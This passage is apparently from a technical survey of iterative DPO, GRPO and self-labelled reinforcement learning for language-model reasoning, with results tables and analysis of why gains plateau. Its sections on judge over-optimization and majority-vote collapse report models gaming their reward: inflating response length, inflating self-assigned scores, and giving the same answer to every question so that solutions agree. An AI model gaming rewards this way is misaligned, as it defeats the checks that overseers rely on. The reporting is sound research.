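GRPO scored 7.5 points higher than iterative DPO on average, and nearly two-thirds of that gap came from Minerva Math. But the DPO runs used Zhang and colleagues' code and trained in rounds, while GRPO used a newer framework that sampled again after every 1,024 problems. RAFT, which trains the model to imitate correct solutions, used the same framework as GRPO.

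The framework may matter more than the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' project, which trained both DPO and RAFT in rounds, DPO led RAFT by 2.6 points on a five-test average. Here, RAFT led DPO by 3.5 points, and RAFT with clipping nearly matched GRPO without using any wrong solutions. More frequent sampling is a plausible reason for the reversal, though the code and settings also changed.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared online GRPO with offline DPO on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across seeds. DPO led by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, and Li didn't run GRPO on the larger models. GRPO's lead at 1.5 billion didn't carry over to MATH, where all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of each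 other. Li attributes much of the GSM8K difference to how well the models format their answers. None of 19 alternatives to the DPO loss was significantly better than the original, which again suggests that the loss matters less than where the solutions come from.

How much offline DPO loses also varies by model. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on one fixed batch of MATH solutions. Offline DPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on seven tests from 38.8% to 47.9%, but left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's at about 29.7%. A new offline loss, which weakens the penalty on wrong solutions before it can damage right ones, raised the Qwen model's average to 51.8%. Oh and colleagues report that this loss comes close to GRPO's accuracy with far less computation.

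Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, found that infrequent refreshing can even beat nearly online GRPO. Their method, OAPL, starts from the same exact solution as DPO but estimates the term that DPO cancels. For each sampled solution, it minimizes

$$\Big(\beta \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - \big(r(y) - \hat V\big)\Big)^2, \qquad \hat V = \beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} e^{r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

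where $q$ is the model that wrote the solutions. If 17 of 30 solutions are right and $\beta$ is 1, then $\hat V$ is 0.68. The loss is lowest when right solutions become 1.38 times as probable and wrong ones about half as probable. DPO has no such stopping point. A finite target may help explain why OAPL can train on old solutions for longer.

Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking three times each with OAPL and GRPO. OAPL refreshed the sampling model every 50 updates, while GRPO's solutions were at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on three sets of recent competition problems, and its entropy didn't collapse as GRPO's did. OAPL training also stayed stable with a refresh every 100 updates.

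For programming, they refreshed the model only once, after about 400 updates, so the run amounted to two rounds. The resulting model matched DeepCoder, which another team had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO, and training it took about 200,000 sampled solutions instead of 650,000.

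## Rounds scored by a model or by a vote instead of an answer check

Most of the mathematics experiments so far relied on reference answers, but chat requests rarely have them and new mathematics problems often lack them too. Researchers then have to get labels elsewhere, usually from a learned judge or from the model itself, which can grade its own solutions or vote on the answer. The quality of these labels can change during training because the responses change, and sometimes the judge does too.

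### Chat models that grade themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B to score its own responses. They first fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair for DPO.

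The table shows the fine-tuned model's results through two rounds. The AlpacaEval win rate is how often GPT-4 judges the model's response better than GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the model's responses out of 10.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
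| MT-Bench, other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge's preferences, so the size of a chat gain cannot be compared with the size of a gain in GSM8K accuracy. The change in gains from round to round is easier to compare. Here the gains were nearly equal, with the win rate rising by 5.4 points and then by 5.1.

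Responses also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the higher win rates. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models by a growing margin, but people can favour longer answers too.

Yuan and colleagues' training did not improve the model's mathematics. The 2.6-point drop on GSM8K is just within sampling error, but the 4.4-point drop on ARC-Challenge is well outside it. Two rounds with an answer check raised the chat version of the same model by 22 points on GSM8K. But that run trained on GSM8K's own problems, while Yuan and colleagues used general prompts, so the source of the labels doesn't explain the whole difference. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only training also lowered mathematics scores.

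#### Four rounds with limited length

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampling 5,000 prompts for each. One version repeated the self-rewarding method. The other also trained the model to judge better during the first two rounds. The model compared two of its own judgements of the same response, and the better and worse judgements became another DPO pair.

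Both versions restrained response length by how they chose pairs. Suppose the scores for a prompt range from 3.8 to 4.8 and the tolerance, $\rho$, is 0.4. All responses that score at least 4.4 count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the longest of those that score 4.2 or less.

The win rates below include AlpacaEval's correction for length, and the lengths are in characters.

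| Round | Self-rewarding, win rate | Length | With judge training, win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Length barely changed, so it can't account for these gains. The self-rewarding version seems to level off in the fourth round, when it gained 0.6 points. It also slipped from 28.2% to 27.3% on Arena-Hard. With judge training, the gains were 2.4, 4.8, 2.8 and 4.0 points, with no clear decline. A test with 805 prompts can't reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 points, so the variation between rounds may be chance. Mathematics was again an exception, improving only slightly over the original model.

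Other self-judged runs peaked earlier. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) had models judge their own responses for three rounds on the same prompts. The length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model that had already gone through DPO went from 18.2% to 20.3%, 21.8% and then 16.9%. Zephyr 7B peaked after one round. Reusing prompts may have hastened the decline, but these runs also differ from the four-round experiment in their models and in how they handled length.

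### When the judge's score rises and quality doesn't

A learned judge's score depends partly on the quality of a response and partly on the judge's errors, so the highest-scoring of several responses tends to be one the judge has overrated. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. But if the judge consistently favours a trait such as length, nearly every pair trains the model toward that trait. The next round then starts from responses that already have more of it, which is how a model comes to over-optimize a judge.

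*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds on pairs ranked by the reward model Starling-RM-34B. With plain DPO, the raw win rate climbed quickly, but the average response length grew to 5,600, nearly three times GPT-4's, and the win rate after correction for length was 12%. Adding a length penalty to the loss brought the final model to 50.5%.

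Even with the penalty, the average reward of the sampled responses rose over three rounds while accuracy on one independent measure fell. The reward went from −6.57 to −5.28 and then −4.31, while accuracy in the leaderboard column that normally holds GSM8K went from 73.7% to 66.4% and then 65.8%. Judging by the final win rate, the higher reward did reflect better chat responses. It was a poor guide to mathematical accuracy, and the reward model may have scored few mathematical responses.

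Raw win rates can hide over-optimization because the evaluation judge may share the training judge's bias. AlpacaEval introduced length-controlled win rates for this reason. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes them as a way to reduce the effect of response length. AlpacaEval fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and estimates how often the evaluated model would win if both responses were equally long.

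Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* repeated the fourth self-rewarding round with a tolerance of 0.3 instead of 0, responses shrank from 2,063 characters to 1,806. The raw win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. The correction removes only length bias, so any other bias that the two judges share can still inflate the win rate.

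A judge that trains along with the model can also become more generous. After two rounds of judge training, the average score the model gave to a fixed set of responses had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The comparisons between judgements seem to have caused this. The model picked the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second.

Higher scores alone don't harm DPO, which uses only the ranking of responses, and the judge's agreement with GPT-4 didn't fall. But when most scores are close to 5, good and excellent responses become hard to tell apart, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists as a limit on further progress.

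### Reference answers, votes and a reward model on the same problems

Chat experiments can't show what an answer check adds, because chat responses have no answer to check. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* offers a closer comparison. Besides rerunning Pang and colleagues' procedure, it trained the same Llama 3 8B base model on GSM8K and MATH with labels from either ArmoRM, a reward model, or a majority vote among the model's own solutions.

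The voting version samples eight solutions to each problem and groups them by final answer. A solution with the most common answer is chosen and one with the least common answer is rejected. If five solutions to Natalia's problem give 72, two give 144 and one gives 24, a solution ending in 72 is chosen and the one ending in 24 is rejected. The pair's weight in the loss is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, here (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The loss also includes an NLL term. In the first round, a problem is excluded if its most common answer gets less than half the votes.

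| Starting model and labels | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 41.2% | – | 14.5% | – |
| Reference answers | 61.4% | 64.3% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| Majority vote | 61.0% | 63.9% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Reward model | 48.7% | 50.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 43.1% | – | 15.7% | – |
| Reference answers | 60.1% | 65.5% | 22.4% | 22.9% |
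| Majority vote | 61.6% | 64.2% | 19.4% | 23.2% |
| Reward model | 58.6% | 60.0% | 20.7% | 20.7% |

Accuracy leveled off first when the reward model scored the rounds. The second round never produced a detectable gain with the reward model, but it did in three of the four cases each with reference answers and with votes. Final accuracy with the reward model was 5 to 14 points lower than with reference answers on GSM8K and about 2 points lower on MATH. This is some of the most direct evidence that answer checks change where accuracy levels off, since the models and training problems are the same.

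This comparison covers only one reward model, ArmoRM, which should have had an advantage because its training data drew on both problem sets. In the paper, it still ranked a wrong solution above a right one more often than voting did. In Tu and colleagues' one-round test on Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, a reward model did about as well as an answer check.

#### How voting came so close

Voting was helped by model-invented problems and by weights, both of which the reference-answer version lacked. The model invented about 5,100 of the 6,500 problems in the second GSM8K round. Without the weights, voting reached 62.6% on GSM8K and 18.7% on MATH after two rounds, and the 1.6-point deficit on MATH is larger than sampling error. The near tie therefore doesn't mean that a vote is as good as a reference answer for a given problem.

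It does show that agreement is a useful sign of correctness for this model, because several solutions seldom share the same wrong answer. Requiring stronger agreement also gives more accurate labels, but fewer of them. The first-round results on MATH are below.

| Votes required for the top answer | Training problems | Accuracy of chosen minus rejected solutions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
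| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

A third round of voting raised the model's accuracy by less than half a point on each benchmark, to 64.2% on GSM8K and 19.8% on MATH. A likely reason is that the accuracy of the vote did not improve. On GSM8K it was 71.5% after the first round, 71.1% after the second and 70.8% after the third. As in Tu and colleagues' run with a retrained reward model, the later rounds made the majority answer more common but no more accurate.

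### A model that judges its own steps

A model can also grade its own mathematics by reading it, but scoring a whole solution is hard to do well. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o assign such scores, and its agreement with people was 0.32. Agreement rose to 0.88 when GPT-4o chose the better of two steps instead.

They therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math models to compare individual steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution continues from the winner, so one problem can supply several preference pairs. If all six candidates tie, the model goes back a step.

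| MATH accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, judging steps | 69.5% | 69.7% | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| 7B, scoring whole solutions | 69.0% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| 72B, judging steps | 75.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| 72B, scoring whole solutions | 76.4% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 76.1% |

Only the 7B model that judged steps made a detectable gain, of 3.8 points over three rounds. The fine-tuning before those rounds had added 17.8 points. GSM8K accuracy barely rose, from 88.5% to 88.8% for the 7B model and from 92.6% to 93.7% for the 72B model.

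With whole-solution scoring, the 72B model's six-test average fell from 58.5% to 55.8% in the last round. Six problems on the small AMC23 and AIME24 sets account for the entire drop.

The 7B model's largest gain came in the second round, whereas gains in other experiments usually shrank from round to round. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of problems each round, from 400 to 800 to 1,200, which may have offset that decline.

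The judge's accuracy stayed about the same throughout, at 92% to 93% for the 7B model and 95% to 96% for the 72B model. Those figures come from a fixed set of 500 comparisons, so they don't measure how well the judge handled steps written by later models. The judge's initial training relied on two other models, OpenAI's o1 and a process reward model trained on human step labels.

On MATH, the average number of steps in the 72B model's solutions also fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average length of a step grew from 61 to 97. Multiplying the averages gives a total length of about 510 before and 535 after. Longer steps evidently won more comparisons, but total length grew only slightly, unlike in chat.

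### Why a vote can improve a model and then ruin it

Training on votes raises the probability of the most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but 40% of a model's solutions give 12 and only 30% give 15, with the rest scattered among other wrong answers. The vote then picks 12. If each round reached the exact optimum from the DPO derivation with $\beta = 1$, and the resulting model became the reference for the next round, each round would multiply the odds of 12 by $e$, about 2.7.

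| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of solutions ending in 12 | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Share ending in 15 | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

If 12 were correct, the same rounds would raise accuracy from 40% to 93%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most probable answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The method helps overall as long as the vote is more accurate than a single attempt, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) says this must hold in every round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common on harder problems.

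If this process acted on each problem separately, the model would settle on its original majority answer to every problem, and accuracy would level off at that of the first vote. For accuracy to collapse, training on some problems must change the answers to others.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports such a change during online training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average reward from voting rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while true accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered nearly every problem with 1, so its solutions always agreed. The final accuracy matches the share of problems whose correct answer was 1.

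*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a similar case from science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward. An answer check can pass faulty reasoning, but it wouldn't reward a model for giving the same answer to every question.

### Label accuracy over the rounds

If bad labels cause the decline, label accuracy should fall before the decline begins. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a system that uses no outside problems. One copy of the model, the Challenger, learns to write questions that the other copy, the Solver, answers inconsistently. The Solver then trains with GRPO on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agree, using the most common answer as the label.

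Another model, Gemini, checked samples of the labels for Qwen3-4B-Base. The last two columns show a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests | Correct labels | Accuracy, single model | Correct labels, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6% | – | 42.6% | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
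| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

Label accuracy had dropped by 15 points when the two-model system's gain shrank from 5.5 points to 0.4, and by 22 points before the system declined in the fourth round. With a single model, the labels were worse and the decline began earlier. This order of events fits the explanation.

However, Huang and colleagues argue that label errors aren't the only cause, because the decline didn't begin at any particular error rate. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round and got worse in the second, when 53.4% of its labels were correct. The 4B model was still improving in the third round, when only 48.8% of its labels were correct. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its biases.

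A model can tolerate so many wrong labels partly because most of the individual rewards may still be right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) measures label accuracy and reward accuracy separately. If three of ten solutions share a wrong answer, two are correct and five have other, scattered wrong answers, the vote produces a wrong label. The five scattered solutions still correctly receive no reward, so half of the ten rewards match those of an answer check.

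#### Harder questions or worse labels

R-Zero's questions also changed from round to round. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, so label accuracy would have fallen even if the Solver hadn't changed.

Some questions had no valid answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that by the fifth round, only 28% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter were valid. The filter favors invalid questions because it keeps those on which the Solver's answers disagree, and ill-posed questions cause such disagreement. To test the effect, the paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a set of 1,273 questions and on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid ones. It concludes that invalid questions contribute to the decline.

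*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests the labels more directly. It ran GRPO with true labels, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after removing the wrong ones. With all the vote labels, the model improved at first and then deteriorated quickly, and label accuracy fell continually before the sharp drop. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable. The model still learned from its own output in that run, which suggests that wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse. Removing them requires the reference answers, so it serves only as a diagnosis.

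#### Delaying the decline

Better labels may delay the peak in accuracy. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran seven rounds of self-play on Qwen3-8B-Base. Without guidance, average accuracy on five mathematics tests peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. In a closely related unguided run with a looser filter, label accuracy, measured against human-verified reference answers, fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

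The DiagEvo method records the Solver's recurring mistakes and aims new questions at them. It also drops questions whose two leading answers have similar numbers of votes. On the same fifth-round questions, label accuracy was 75% instead of 65%. Test accuracy rose to 72.3% in the fifth round, then fell to 71.4% by the seventh.

The peak came two rounds later and was nearly 3 points higher, but scores still declined afterward. The record of mistakes also changed what the model trained on, so the improvement can't be attributed to cleaner labels alone. When Wei and colleagues ran a version without the filter on close votes, the final average was 1.4 points lower.

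Label accuracy rose steadily over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which combines labelled problems with others that the model labels itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) keeps a fixed problem set and uses rephrased versions of the questions to make the vote harder to game. With plain voting on MATH, vote accuracy for its Qwen models eventually fell sharply, but it stayed stable with the rephrased questions.

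## Why the gains shrink

Wrong labels help to explain why models trained on majority votes eventually get worse. Accuracy also levelled off in runs that checked solutions against reference answers, although the answer key stayed the same in every round and there is little evidence that false positives lowered accuracy. Four other causes are plausible. Fewer problems may yield a preference pair, the unsolved problems may be too hard for the model, its solutions may become too similar, or it may keep improving on its training problems without getting better at new ones. Several of these can act at once, and most experiments change more than one of them.

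### The supply of pairs

Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability $p$. A sample of $N$ solutions yields a pair unless all of them are right or all are wrong, so the chance of a pair is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | 2 solutions | 8 solutions | 30 solutions | 512 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
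| 95% or 5% | 10% | 34% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 99% or 1% | 2% | 8% | 26% | 99% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% | 40% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model almost always solves is as unlikely to yield a pair as one it almost never solves. Training can therefore raise or lower the supply of pairs. Raising the model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50% makes a pair nearly certain, and raising it further to 99% makes a pair unlikely again. Gains shrank both on ARC-Challenge, where Llama 2 started at 78%, and on GSM8K and MATH, where Llama 3 8B started much lower. Pairs ran short on ARC-Challenge, but the number of usable problems grew on GSM8K and MATH, possibly because of the difference in starting scores.

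In *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, Rao and colleagues test more directly whether supply matters. Their method, SAI-DPO, favours the model's weak topics and drops the easiest 30% of usable problems. It identifies the weak topics at the start of each round from eight solutions to each problem in a 1% sample of the problem pool.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.4% on eight tests. Eight rounds of SAI-DPO with 48,000 pairs raised the average to 53.7%, while ordinary iterative DPO reached 52.0% with 67,000 pairs. Rao and colleagues also varied how many pairs they kept to see which ones mattered.

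| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67,000 | 53.8% |
| Hardest 70% (SAI-DPO) | 48,000 | 53.7% |
| Hardest half | 34,000 | 52.1% |
| Easiest half | 34,000 | 43.3% |

Excluding the small AIME24 test, the 48,000 pairs left after dropping 19,000 easy ones scored 1.4 points higher than the full set. On AIME24, the full set scored over 10 points higher. The easiest half of the pairs raised accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the hardest half. A run can therefore produce as many pairs as before but too few useful ones. That may have happened to Llama 2 on GSM8K, but it is a less likely explanation on MATH, where the model still failed most of the time.

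SAI-DPO's lead over ordinary iterative DPO is weaker evidence about supply. More than half of the 1.7-point difference comes from the small AIME24 and AMC23 tests. Choosing problems by topic also seems to have mattered more than choosing them by difficulty, since accuracy fell by 2.3 points without topic selection and by 1.2 without difficulty selection. Rao and colleagues report that SAI-DPO improved faster than ordinary iterative DPO and peaked earlier, so better selection sped up the gains but did not prevent the plateau.

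Sampling many more solutions also increases the supply. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from ProRL, an NVIDIA project that ran online reinforcement learning for unusually long. The model's mathematics scores had stopped rising after 3,000 steps with 16 solutions per problem. They rose again with 512 solutions per problem, while continuing with 16 eventually lowered them. As the formula predicts, fewer problems dropped out for having only right or only wrong solutions. But a larger sample also includes more of the model's rarer solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from supply and how much from variety.

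### Problems out of reach

Gains would shrink even with an unlimited supply of pairs if the model could improve only on problems it already solves some of the time. The exact solution used to derive DPO shows why. Give right solutions a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The update multiplies the probability of every right solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the wrong ones alone, and then divides everything by $Z$. That division cancels in the odds of success, so

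$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In an idealized case with $\beta = 0.91$, the factor is 3. Half the problems start with a 50% chance of success and the other half with none. Replacing the reference model each round raises the odds of success on the first half from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and then 81, while the odds on the second half stay at zero. The table shows average accuracy for this case and for two versions with a fixed reference.

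| Round | Reference replaced | Reference fixed | GRPO, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 37.5% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 49.4% | 37.5% | 39.7% |

When the reference is replaced each round, accuracy rises by 12.5, 7.5, 3.2 and 1.2 points and approaches a ceiling of 50%. The curve looks much like the published ones, even though every round multiplies the odds by the same factor. With a fixed reference, the first round already reaches the optimum, and later rounds return to it.

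The last column follows Mroueh (2025), who in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* analysed GRPO with a fixed reference. This version of GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the chance of success after round $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right).$$

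As the model becomes more consistently right, the standard deviation falls and the same reward has more weight. The chance of success can therefore keep rising after the first round even though the reference stays fixed. In the table, $\beta$ is set to 1.82 so that the first round again triples the odds, and the chance of success on solvable problems settles at about 80%. Mroueh proves that if the chance of success settles, it does so above its starting value, unless it starts at 0 or 1, where it stays. For some values of $\beta$, it swings up and down instead of settling.

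Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh plotted the success rates of a few randomly chosen problems during training. Some climbed quickly to 100%, some oscillated, and those that started at zero barely moved, as the theory predicts.

The analysis doesn't cover a reference that is replaced each round, but experiments suggest that replacement helps. With a fixed reference, Gemma appeared to gain nothing after the first round. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's validation scores fell late in a long GRPO run, then rose again after the reference was reset with the other settings unchanged. The reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages, so the new reference may not fully explain the rise.

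Actual DPO rounds fall far short of the idealized update, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A problem solved once in a thousand attempts would then be solved 96% of the time, and no published curve shows a jump like that. When an answer check decides which solutions are preferred, the DPO loss has no finite optimum, so the learning rate and stopping point determine how far each round goes. The example is therefore useful for explaining the shape of a curve, but it can't be used to predict the curve's values.

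A real model gives every possible text some probability, so its chance of solving a problem is never exactly zero. In practice, though, a problem is out of reach when sampling can't find a correct solution. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, tripling the odds 13 times would raise its chance above 50%. But 30 attempts would have only a 0.003% chance of including a correct solution, so the problem would almost certainly yield no preference pair to train on.

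This explanation fits the small change in pass@n for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, but it fits Llama 2 less well. Llama 2's majority votes showed that it could solve many of the MATH problems it still got wrong. On GSM8K, training used human-written solutions to include even the problems it hadn't solved, and the gains still shrank. But those solutions may have helped little if the model assigned them very low probability.

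### Solutions that become too alike

The idealized update multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. A real round trains only on the solutions it samples. If the model uses some valid method in 1% of its solutions, a set of 30 samples will miss that method 74% of the time, and training on the other solutions can make it rarer. In *BroRL*, Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this problem, in which the model chooses a single token and is updated once. Sampled tokens always raise the total probability of correct tokens, while unsampled tokens can raise or lower it, though their effect shrinks as the sample grows.

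Gains could shrink as a model's solutions become less varied, because the next round has fewer distinct mistakes to correct and fewer good solutions to reinforce. Gemma stalled on MATH when training didn't include solutions from an older model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved again when Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature. Both effects are small enough to be partly due to chance. Adding the older model's solutions and raising the temperature could also have produced more usable preference pairs, so neither experiment isolates the effect of variety.

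Longer training can reduce the variety of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which for mathematics means online training with an answer check. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average accuracy on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

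The timing doesn't show that lost variety stopped accuracy from rising, because the model was also training repeatedly on the same problems. In a later variant, Chen and colleagues stopped updating on problems that the model solved at least six times out of eight. After training, pass@256 on the two tests was 3 to 4 points higher than in the full run, but single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower, so preserving variety didn't by itself raise the accuracy plateau in this variant.

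### Improvement that stays with the training problems

Chen and colleagues' run also gives the clearest evidence of a gap between training and test problems. Accuracy rose on both for the first five passes. After that, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed around 72%. By the end, the model solved 64.3% of its training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0%.

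The model was evidently still learning from its data after test accuracy levelled off, so a lack of usable or reachable problems had not halted training. But what it learned no longer carried over to new problems. Chen and colleagues didn't run a comparison with fresh problems, so test accuracy might have stalled near 72% even with them.

It is also unclear whether three or four rounds of DPO are enough to produce this gap. Pang and colleagues suspected that reusing problems caused Llama 2's plateau, but they don't report its success rate on the training problems. If that rate kept rising while test accuracy flattened, it would support their explanation. The Gemma and Qwen runs don't settle whether reusing problems causes a plateau, since Gemma's MATH accuracy could stall even with new problems each round, and Tu and colleagues' Qwen model may have kept learning from problems it had already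 seen.

### Better odds or new ability

If training only makes a model more likely to solve problems it can already solve, the starting model limits how much it can improve. Researchers disagree about whether training is limited in this way, and most of the evidence they cite comes from online reinforcement learning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training by pass@k, which is the same measure as pass@n. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one of the team's training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

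With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the untrained model's. This improved pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap, so reduced randomness explains only part of it. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every number of attempts. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and adds no new reasoning.

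#### Longer training and other tasks

The best-known reply, ProRL (2025), argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting point, according to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026). *Scaling Up RL* used about 16,000 GPU-hours and added programming, science and logic puzzles to the mathematics. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't settle whether the model can solve new problems, since it could score higher just by more reliably solving problems it could already solve.

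*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *BroRL*, tested ProRL's models with up to thousands of attempts per problem. The second version solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 problems and lost 62. On one graph-colouring task, the first version succeeded 96% of the time in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Long training therefore added some ability, mostly outside mathematics, but the losses were larger.

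Changing the reward can help a model learn problems that it never solves when trained with an all-or-nothing reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not solve a family of programming tasks, and it learned nothing from a reward given only for fully correct programs. It began to improve when given partial credit for each test passed. Training then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, and after about 450 more steps with almost no complete successes, the model suddenly learned to solve nearly all of the tasks. Checking only the final answer to a math problem provides no such partial credit.

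#### The evidence of 2026

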